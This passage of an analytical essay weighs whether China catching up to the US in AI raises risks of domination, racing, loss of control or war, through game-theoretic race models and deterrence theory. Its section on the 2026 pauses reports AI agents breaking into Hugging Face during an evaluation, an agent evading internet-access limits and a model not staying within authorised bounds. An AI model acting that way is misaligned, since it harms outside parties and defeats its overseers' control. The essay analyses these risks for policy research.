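| 6 months | One state wins | Balance | Balance |
| 12 months | Balance | Balance | Balance |

Catching up matters only in the two middle rows. If an attack takes two months, even equal states can't protect themselves, and whichever starts first wins. If it takes a year, the laggard is safe even without catching up. A Chinese catch-up might change little, because overcoming China's nuclear deterrent would probably take the United States much longer than eight months.

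The model is too pessimistic about nuclear powers in another way. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack almost every time unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The penalties they suggest for an AI system include the loss of trade, but a government that failed to disarm a nuclear power could lose its largest cities.

### The case for a single power

A state without rivals would have no other great power to fight or race against. It could delay a dangerous AI system for five years without worrying that somebody else would build it first. It could also enforce limits on AI and other weapons everywhere, whereas two rivals would have to agree on the limits and check each other's compliance.

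A single power might emerge even if nobody planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note described as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the board would control a system that might be able to run nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop them from building superintelligence. Forethought thinks this depends on how quickly the AI improves, how long it keeps improving and whether the project can manage without outsiders. It also considers less dramatic outcomes in which competitors soon catch up.

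Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government to end up in a position to rule the rest, because the company's own government could seize control of it. A project led by one government has no higher authority that could do the same. Other countries might still preserve a balance by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips until the leader shared its model.

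If the first project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer several democracies to run it together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation. Each country's share of the votes would depend partly on its size but would stay fixed, because otherwise a country could gain control by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty.

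Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power to include everyone in the government, and it gives two other main reasons for leaving authoritarian countries out. The first is public opinion. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The second, Forethought argues, is that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80.

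But the factor by which the number of people represented grows is a poor guide to diversity. By that measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of 100 people, a 100-fold increase, would be a bigger improvement than extending representation from 100 million people to all 8 billion, an 80-fold increase. Hardly anyone outside the original 100 million would accept that.

The guarantees are a more serious difficulty, because nobody could make a coalition strong enough to rule the world keep its promises. The temporary arrangement has the same weakness. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose members did renegotiate their original agreement, but none of them could have ruled the world by refusing. Forethought acknowledges that countries left out might steal models, neglect safety or attack to prevent a world government. They would have less reason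 to do so if they were strong enough to enforce the promises themselves, which is an argument for some kind of balance.

A single power would be free to slow down, but its rulers might still hurry because they wanted wealth, longer lives or more control at home. If they made a serious mistake, no other state would have the strength to correct it.

### What a balance leaves unprotected

A balance limits what states can do to each other, but it may do nothing for the people living in them. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments didn't intervene, partly because they feared a wider war. AI could make repression easier for both sides of a new balance. The balance would then stop either government from ruling the world, but everyone might still live under one repressive government or the other.

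The two strongest states can also cooperate against everybody else. In 1968, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty has probably made the world safer, but it also preserved their advantage. The leaders in AI could similarly agree to keep the best systems to themselves and divide the resources of space between them.

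A balance between rivals would give smaller countries some bargaining power that they wouldn't have under a single ruler. After the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union. But the superpowers also fought in or supplied weapons for wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and most of the dead came from those countries.

Competition can also force both sides to give up things they value. Suppose two countries with equal economies could each grow by 25% a year using AI, but one accepts 20% to keep people in charge of important decisions. After 20 years, its rival's economy will be about 2.3 times as large. If that difference threatens the slower country's security, it will probably hand over those decisions to AI too, even if people in both countries would rather not.

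Waltz's theory suggests that a state doesn't have to match its rival's growth, even if it ends up poorer, as long as it has enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The pressure to keep up would be much harder to resist if the faster-growing state could eventually build a reliable missile defence or claim most of the resources in space.

### Could middle powers provide the balance?

People who fear both American and Chinese domination might prefer a coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and others as the counterweight. Waltz thought middle powers couldn't combine into a great power. He argued that nuclear forces "do not add up", because the quality of the technology matters more than the number of weapons. To reach the highest quality, the members would have to collaborate fully, which European governments had never managed. A country also wouldn't let its allies decide whether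 to use nuclear weapons, since that decision could destroy it.

NATO was not an equal partnership financially either. According to Waltz, the United States paid about 60% of NATO's military costs in 1978, while the next-largest contributor, West Germany, paid 11.5%.

AI would be easier to pool in one respect, because several countries can buy chips together, train one model and each keep a copy, so no member has to trust another to run it in an emergency. But the model's quality still matters, and these countries are short of compute and have no developer near the frontier. At first they would probably depend on open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese. A third bloc might therefore need China, the lagging state, to keep catching up and publishing its models.

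Middle powers have some leverage over the chip industry. The Netherlands is home to the only company that sells EUV machines, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most important chips. Together these countries could demand access to the leader's models, or limits on their use, as a condition of supplying the leader. But the threat works slowly, because withholding machines affects factories that will open in a few years, not data centres that already have their chips. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American protection, so they would find it hard to threaten Washington.

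The number of independent powers matters too. If a leader faces three rivals and has an independent 80% chance of overcoming each, it has only a 51% chance of overcoming all three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that AI systems are more likely to defend than to attack when there are several of them and none is sure that it is ahead. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion about governments, because he thought uncertainty among several great powers led to miscalculation and war. The AI systems in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument weigh the odds before they act, whereas Waltz feared that governments would misjudge how strong and reliable opposing coalitions were. His worry seems more relevant to the next few years, while people still make these decisions.

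Joining the leader's project, as Forethought proposes, might give middle powers more influence than building a rival to it. But their votes would count for little if all the data centres were in the United States and a president decided to ignore them. They would need some physical control, such as data centres on their own territory or the ability to shut the system down, and would have to demand it early, while the leader still needed their chips and machines.

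## Does a closer race make loss of control more likely?

A rival strong enough to stop one state from dominating the world may also be close enough to build superintelligence first. Each side then has a reason to skip slow precautions, such as months of testing before giving an AI system important work. Skipping them makes people more likely to lose control of the system. This is probably the most serious objection to a balance between rivals.

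Game theorists have modeled races in which states or companies trade safety for speed. Enmity makes the race more dangerous in all of these models, but a narrow gap is more dangerous than a wide one in only some of them.

### A model in which catching up is harmful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

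Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by going just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

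*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the capability gap and *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 20% if the gap is 0.8 and 80% if the gap is 0.2. Catching up is harmful here because the leader has to give up precautions to stay ahead. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero at the wider gap and 60% at the narrower one.

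These gaps are not in months. A gap of 1 means that the leader could take every precaution and still finish level with a rival that took none. If taking every precaution delays a team by ten months, an eight-month lead is a gap of 0.8. The risk of disaster then depends on how long safety takes:

| Delay from taking every precaution | Enmity | Risk with an eight-month lag | Risk with a two-month lag |
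|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 months | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 months | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 24 months | 1 | 67% | 92% |

A lagging state's catch-up raises the risk of losing control most when the leader's head start is about as long as it needs to make superintelligence safe. If that work takes two years, an eight-month lead is too short even before the lagging state narrows it. Nobody knows how long the work would take, so we can't use the model to determine which of its cases we are in.

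The risk also depends on the number of teams. If capabilities vary at random between zero and the amount of capability a team gives up by taking full precautions, and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The model also implies that if two teams are exactly level, they take no precautions and disaster is certain, even if they barely mind losing to each other. In the model, the slightest cut in safety guarantees victory, so each team keeps undercutting the other. Real research is less predictable, so a team that skips one test can't be sure of finishing first.

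Sharing the winnings has the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give a share τ of its profits to good causes. If the teams dislike that use of the money *w* times as much as a disaster, the promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*). With *w* at 0.2, a promise to give away half the profits cuts an enmity of 1 to 0.56, and the risk with a gap of 0.2 falls from 80% to 64%. A promise to give away 90% reduces the risk to zero. The proposal concerns companies, and it would be harder to make a state keep such a promise when it had just won a race for superintelligence.

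### A model in which it can help

A lagging state may be more dangerous while it is behind than after it catches up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach this result in a working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model in which two states learn about a technology over time.

There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning but raises the chance of an accident that would harm both states. A state that reaches the third level can win without any risk of disaster, which gives states a reason to wait.

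A laggard may doubt that it would win even if it rushed. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, while rushing gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing to its rival. Score winning as 0, losing as *e* (the level of enmity) and a disaster as 1, with higher scores being worse. Waiting then scores *e* and rushing scores 0.1 + 0.6*e* on average, so rushing is better if enmity is above 0.25. If rushing gives only a 5% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is still 10%, enmity has to be above about 0.67.

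Once the laggard has caught up, it understands the same version of the AI better than it did before. If this lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% and both states deploy that version, the combined risk in one round is about 2%. One example in the paper uses 11% and 1%. The leader may also become more careful, because it no longer has to hurry to finish before a reckless rival causes a disaster.

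Stafford and colleagues find that catching up reduces the risk only if enmity is high and the laggard's older technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise, catching up increases the risk, because the laggard deploys nothing until it has caught up, and then both states deploy. The exception is when enmity is low enough that both states wait for the safe version, in which case there is no risk whether or not the laggard catches up.

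For a state that starts far behind, a partial catch-up could therefore be dangerous even if full parity were fairly safe. At first the state has no chance of winning and doesn't try. As it gets closer, a gamble starts to look worthwhile, and it has a reason to be careful again only when it is nearly level.

### Why the two models disagree

The models make different assumptions about how disasters happen and what a more capable state can do.

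| | Armstrong and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause a disaster | Only the winner | Either state |
| Can the laggard win? | No, if both know who is ahead | Yes, with luck |
| Timing | One decision | States can wait and learn |
| Effect of greater capability | A team can afford more precautions | A state can build the same version more safely |

On the first of these points, the second model is closer to the usual worry about loss of control. An AI system that escapes from a Chinese data centre could do as much harm as one from an American data centre, whichever country is ahead, so a model that ignores the laggard's accidents leaves out part of the danger.

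The assumption that greater capability brings greater safety is more doubtful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state catches up by learning, and what it learns makes its technology safer. A developer that catches up through distillation or theft gets a more capable model without necessarily understanding it. It could match the leader's capabilities while knowing no more than a laggard about how to control them, which would remove the main reason to expect parity to be safer. Catching up through better domestic research would fit the paper's assumption much better than copying.

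Another reason for caution about the optimistic result is that the model sometimes has several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither state gains by changing only its own. Stafford and colleagues compare the safest equilibrium in each situation, but two hostile governments might not trust each other enough to reach it, since in some cases a state holds back only if it expects its rival to hold back too.

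The result still holds if the model is changed so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or so that there are more than two states. The pattern is similar if even the most advanced technology remains risky. But the result requires a lagging state that badly wants to win. This may not be true of China, since there is no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

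Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify helping either side. They suggest that lowering enmity may work better, because in their model higher enmity never reduces the risk.

### What rivals know about each other

Governments act on what they think the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities vary at random between zero and twice the cost of full precautions, the average risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that knows neither capability gains little from a slight cut because it probably won't change who wins.

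*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies the same question for states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In its model, the outcome depends partly on chance. The race's "decisiveness" is how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning, and the higher it is, the less chance matters. One common formula for that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *d* is the lead in performance, *m* is decisiveness and e is Euler's number. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and more than 99% if *m* is 50.

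When two states learn each other's capability, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in competition usually matters more, so a race is safer when each state knows the other's capability than when it knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which even a small lead is likely to win. *Racing to the Precipice* models the extreme case, in which the smallest lead always wins, as an earlier draft of the paper points out (Emery, Park and Trager 2022, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

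AI research seems too unpredictable to be that extreme. A company can spend more on compute than its competitors and still miss an important idea. If research is this unpredictable, reliable public tests of American and Chinese models should usually make the race safer, especially while they show a gap of six to eight months. Publishing the results would be more dangerous if they showed that the two countries were level.

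Decisiveness concerns who wins the race, and enmity is how bad it is to lose. Evidence that an eight-month lead wouldn't let one nuclear power rule another should lower enmity without making the race less decisive. But leaders who believe the loser will be conquered will still take risks to avoid losing, even if they are wrong.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on overall safety. They argue that losers tend to be less capable states that cut more corners, and that each state is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This applies to Chinese and American developers if an accident in either country could harm everyone.

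### How much risk does racing add?

None of these models is meant to predict the probability of a real disaster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer by choosing figures for three competing American companies. The model follows them from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the danger grows with capability and the speed of progress, but safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage.

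If the companies race, this period takes 18 months. If a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months. The effect on the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is:

| | More dangerous case | Less dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% | 25% |
| Common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Added by racing | 69 points | 21 points |

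A company races because it bears only part of the danger it creates, and slowing down makes it less likely to win customers from its competitors. In the more dangerous case, another month's delay would be justified under a common rule if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing company would accept the delay only if the reduction were at least 8.3%, about 33 times as much.

Gan calls these numbers a scenario, and they shouldn't be read as a range that contains the true risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 25% comes from other forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on research and sets the strength of competition to produce that share, so the model can't show that competition is that strong.

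Someone who starts from a lower estimate of the danger can't simply scale the model's results down. Below about 11.8%, no strength of competition in the model makes companies spend half their compute on research, as he assumes they do. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though these aren't limited to worlds where AI advances at full speed.

The model has no lagging competitor, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when China catches up. The nearest comparison is adding equal competitors. In the more dangerous case, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A fifth company doesn't raise it further because the others are already racing as hard as the model allows. An equal Chinese competitor may add less danger if three American companies are already racing than if the US has only one cautious developer.

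If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. Level teams are the most dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, but there a team can break the tie by cutting safety, whereas complete sharing keeps everyone level whatever they do. Chinese developers need months to copy American models, so a head start still has value and developers still have a reason to race.

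### An experiment on falling behind

Theorists have to assume how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to race each other online. Each race had two participants, who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more money immediately.

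The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

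The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. People facing a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

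The clearest pattern, which came from a later, exploratory analysis, was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe in the round after an opponent did. Their odds of doing so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This suggests that cutting corners can spread from one competitor to another.

The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is much weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance (p = 0.11) when the analysis left out participants' first choices. In a simpler analysis, each step *ahead* raised the odds by about 11%, though that result wasn't significant at the usual level. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe when their opponent hadn't were also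 more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

The rules may also explain some of the effect. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe and collect the extra money with almost no risk. Being behind would not protect a government that lost control of an AI system. The participants were ordinary people playing for small sums over about nine rounds, and 44% of them were South African. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that rivals copy each other's recklessness, but it is weak evidence about whether China would become more careful after catching up.

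### Can the leader spend its lead on safety?

People who want the United States to stay ahead often argue that a long lead would let American companies pause when AI becomes really dangerous. If they are eight months ahead at that point, they can stop for several months to study their systems without letting China overtake them, which they couldn't do with a lead of two weeks.

In Gan's model, delay reduces the danger because safety research continues while capability progress slows. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would make catastrophe more likely, since people would spend longer with dangerous systems. If safety research progresses at the rate he assumes, a shared rule that delays the companies by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That reduction requires a longer delay than the current American lead over China would allow.

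When a follower catches up partly by copying, a lead lasts somewhat longer during a pause than the length of the lead suggests. The follower in the earlier example, which copies 10% of the gap each month and settles five months behind, would need nearly seven months to draw level if the leader stopped completely, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks.

A shorter pause wouldn't permanently reduce the lead either. The gap would halve after about three months, but it would gradually return to five months once the leader resumed its old pace. This assumes that the follower doesn't increase its research when it sees a chance to win. If it did, or if the pause gave it time to obtain more chips, the leader might not regain its former lead.

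Most safety rules would shorten the American lead far less than a complete stop would. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If the lead varies with the logarithm of that advantage, rules that used up 1% of American compute would shorten it by roughly two or three days, and rules that used up 10% by roughly 17 to 33 days.

This makes ordinary testing and reporting seem unlikely to slow a company much. Rules that force a company to wait would slow it more, because a compulsory three-month delay before each release could set it back by up to three months, however little compute the delay uses. The company would lose less time if it could keep training its next model during the delay, but the delay would then protect less against losing control during training.

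Safety work can also encourage developers to take new risks. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity between states is fairly low, states avoid the most powerful version of a technology if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements help, and the problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who would have used the dangerous version anyway.

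Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If every company raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing companies also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less compute for customers. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%. If the companies devoted the same share to safety but also followed a common rule on research, the probability would be 4%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. Its audits may make the companies' systems safer, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop them.

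No single company can easily use its country's lead to slow down. An American company that paused for six months might still be level with China, but it would be six months behind its American competitors. If one of Gan's three companies slows almost to a stop, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three slow down that much, the probability falls to 6%.

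### The pauses of 2026

American companies stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for deployment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

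OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company set no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

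These decisions are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down. But the pauses with a known length were short. Two weeks is about 6% to 8% of a lead of six to eight months, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped only part of their work. They were also reacting to things that had already gone wrong. The case for keeping a long lead depends on companies stopping for months before a disaster, when the evidence of danger may be much less clear.

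The incidents happened while China was months behind, so a comfortable national lead hadn't made the leading companies, whose closest competitors were one another, careful enough to prevent them. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

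That condition may be hard to meet in an industry where several American companies release leading models within weeks of each other. Adding two months to China's lag would not change that. But if the American companies all slowed down together, China's lag would matter a great deal, because it would limit how long they could do so without falling behind China.

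## Does a narrowing gap make war or sabotage more likely?

A government that fears its rival's AI can speed up its own, but it can also bomb the rival's data centres, blockade the factories that make the rival's chips, or secretly sabotage a months-long training run. Whether catch-up makes such attacks more likely depends mainly on which state expects to become weaker.

### Why a state might attack before it gets weaker

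War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist explanations for war", James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a rising state can promise to stay moderate, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong. The political scientist Robert Powell later showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when both governments are rational and well informed.

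Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.4 later, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it waits, its rival might let it have everything for the time being. But after the shift, the rival could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war and would refuse any deal that gave it less, so the declining state could keep at most 0.5.

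Let *w* be the share of the total weight that the declining state gives to the period after the shift. Waiting is worth at most (1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 1 − 0.5*w*. If *w* is above 0.8, that is less than the 0.6 the state expects from fighting now, so it prefers to fight. If it expects the rival to offer only the minimum of 0.3 later, it fights whenever *w* is above about 0.57. The rival can expect only 0.2 from a war today, so it would promise the declining state more than 0.5 for ever, but nobody would believe the promise.

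AI might shift power within months. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year gives about 97% of the weight to what happens more than eight months from now. Its decision to go to war therefore depends mainly on whether its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of what is at stake. In the example, the chance falls by 0.3 and the losses add up to 0.2. If each side would lose at least half of what is at stake in a nuclear war, no fall could be large enough to justify starting one. Sabotage might still be worthwhile, because the losses would be much smaller.

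### The laggard's fear and the leader's fear

A laggard may fear that the leader is about to pull away for good, and a leader may fear that its lead is disappearing. Each then has a reason to act early. With the same costs of war, and the best deal that the rival could credibly offer, these are the results for some invented probabilities:

| State that expects to get weaker | Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Fights if *w* is above |
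|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, if the leader pulls away for good | 30% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Leader, if the laggard draws level | 70% | 50% | Never fights |
| Leader, if the laggard overtakes it | 70% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Leader with a near-monopoly, if the laggard draws level | 90% | 50% | 0.5 |

As a lagging state catches up, it has less reason to fear the leader, but the leader starts to fear losing its advantage. Catch-up still seems to reduce the risk of conflict if the lead is modest and the laggard stops at parity, because the leader would then lose less from parity than from a war. But the leader can't know that a fast-growing rival will stop there. A leader that is already far ahead also has the most to lose from parity, so catching up early is probably safer than catching up late.

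Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, is more pessimistic about parity. It holds that peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches that state's strength. Graham Allison popularized a version of the theory as the "Thucydides Trap". He counts 16 cases in 500 years of a rising power threatening to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Some historians dispute his choice of cases. The two cases since 1945 both ended peacefully, which may mean that nuclear weapons have changed the pattern.

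Organski expected the challenger to start the war. The commitment problem suggests the leader would, because a challenger whose chances improve every year has good reason to wait. In that case, the danger would come mostly from Washington if China were catching up and from Beijing if the American lead were widening.

### Would a nuclear power really attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) examines three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. It judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

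The second finding fits the last row of the table. A state with a monopoly on AGI would know what it was about to lose and might have new weapons to defend it, while a state without AGI would have to risk war over a technology that didn't exist yet.

However, the closest historical case, the spread of nuclear weapons, is evidence against this. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, although Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had suggested preventive nuclear strikes. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*), but again the United States did not attack. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in countries that didn't yet have the bomb, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but China and the United States both have it.

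Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States races to build superintelligence, it could lose the race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or lose control of the AI. They treat preventive war as a serious possibility but give reasons to doubt it. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop something as apparently harmless as training an AI model. Still, President Kennedy risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

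Leaders' beliefs about AI could therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the final RAND study as saying that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a lagging state can expect to have time to catch up, so an attack looks less necessary.

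There is a little evidence that people do reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants weren't risking a real war, so their advice may have been bolder than a president's decision would be.

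The experts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how capable the other is, so a faster and more open race might reduce the danger. Miles Brundage expects speed to make governments and companies careless, and warns that a state might strike first if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller points out that this fear could lead to an attack even if the rival had no chance of neutralising the deterrent.

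Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as speed, and a race tends to encourage secrecy. A government may not know the state of its own forces. Rendall and colleagues describe how a hidden cyberattack could leave one side confident in weapons that no longer work, so that both sides enter a war expecting to win. They also note that letting machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. Such a state could thus become more dangerous without choosing to attack.

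### The trap in a race for superintelligence

Many people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) ask what follows if this belief is correct. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first.

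On those assumptions, an American project to build superintelligence threatens China's survival, and China has to act before the project succeeds because it couldn't resist afterwards. China would probably prefer a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope the United States didn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the lagging states regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

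They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of attack by China. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. Or China might think its chance of winning the race was good enough that attacking wasn't worth the risk.

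The last of these requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. A Chinese catch-up could therefore make war less likely and loss of control more likely. Espionage involves a similar tradeoff. People usually have good reasons for wanting better security at AI companies, but if it stops China from keeping up by stealing American research, China could have more reason to attack.

A closer rival also makes holding back look less safe. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it builds superintelligence. If China were so far behind that its chance was only 5%, the United States would hold back.

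Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think both states would prefer mutual restraint. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 2 and its rival scores 0. A state can then expect a higher score from holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint scored only 3, that likelihood would have to be more than 50%.

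RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) weighs the benefits of getting to AGI first against the risks of hurrying. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Whether this describes the real situation depends on how much governments value winning alone. A government that expects to control superintelligence and come out far stronger might prefer winning alone to both sides holding back. It would then race even if it was certain that its rival would not.

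Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. If it couldn't, China would have much less to fear from an American project, and the United States would have less to gain from one. But the argument is a good reply to anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive and still expects China to let the United States finish building it.

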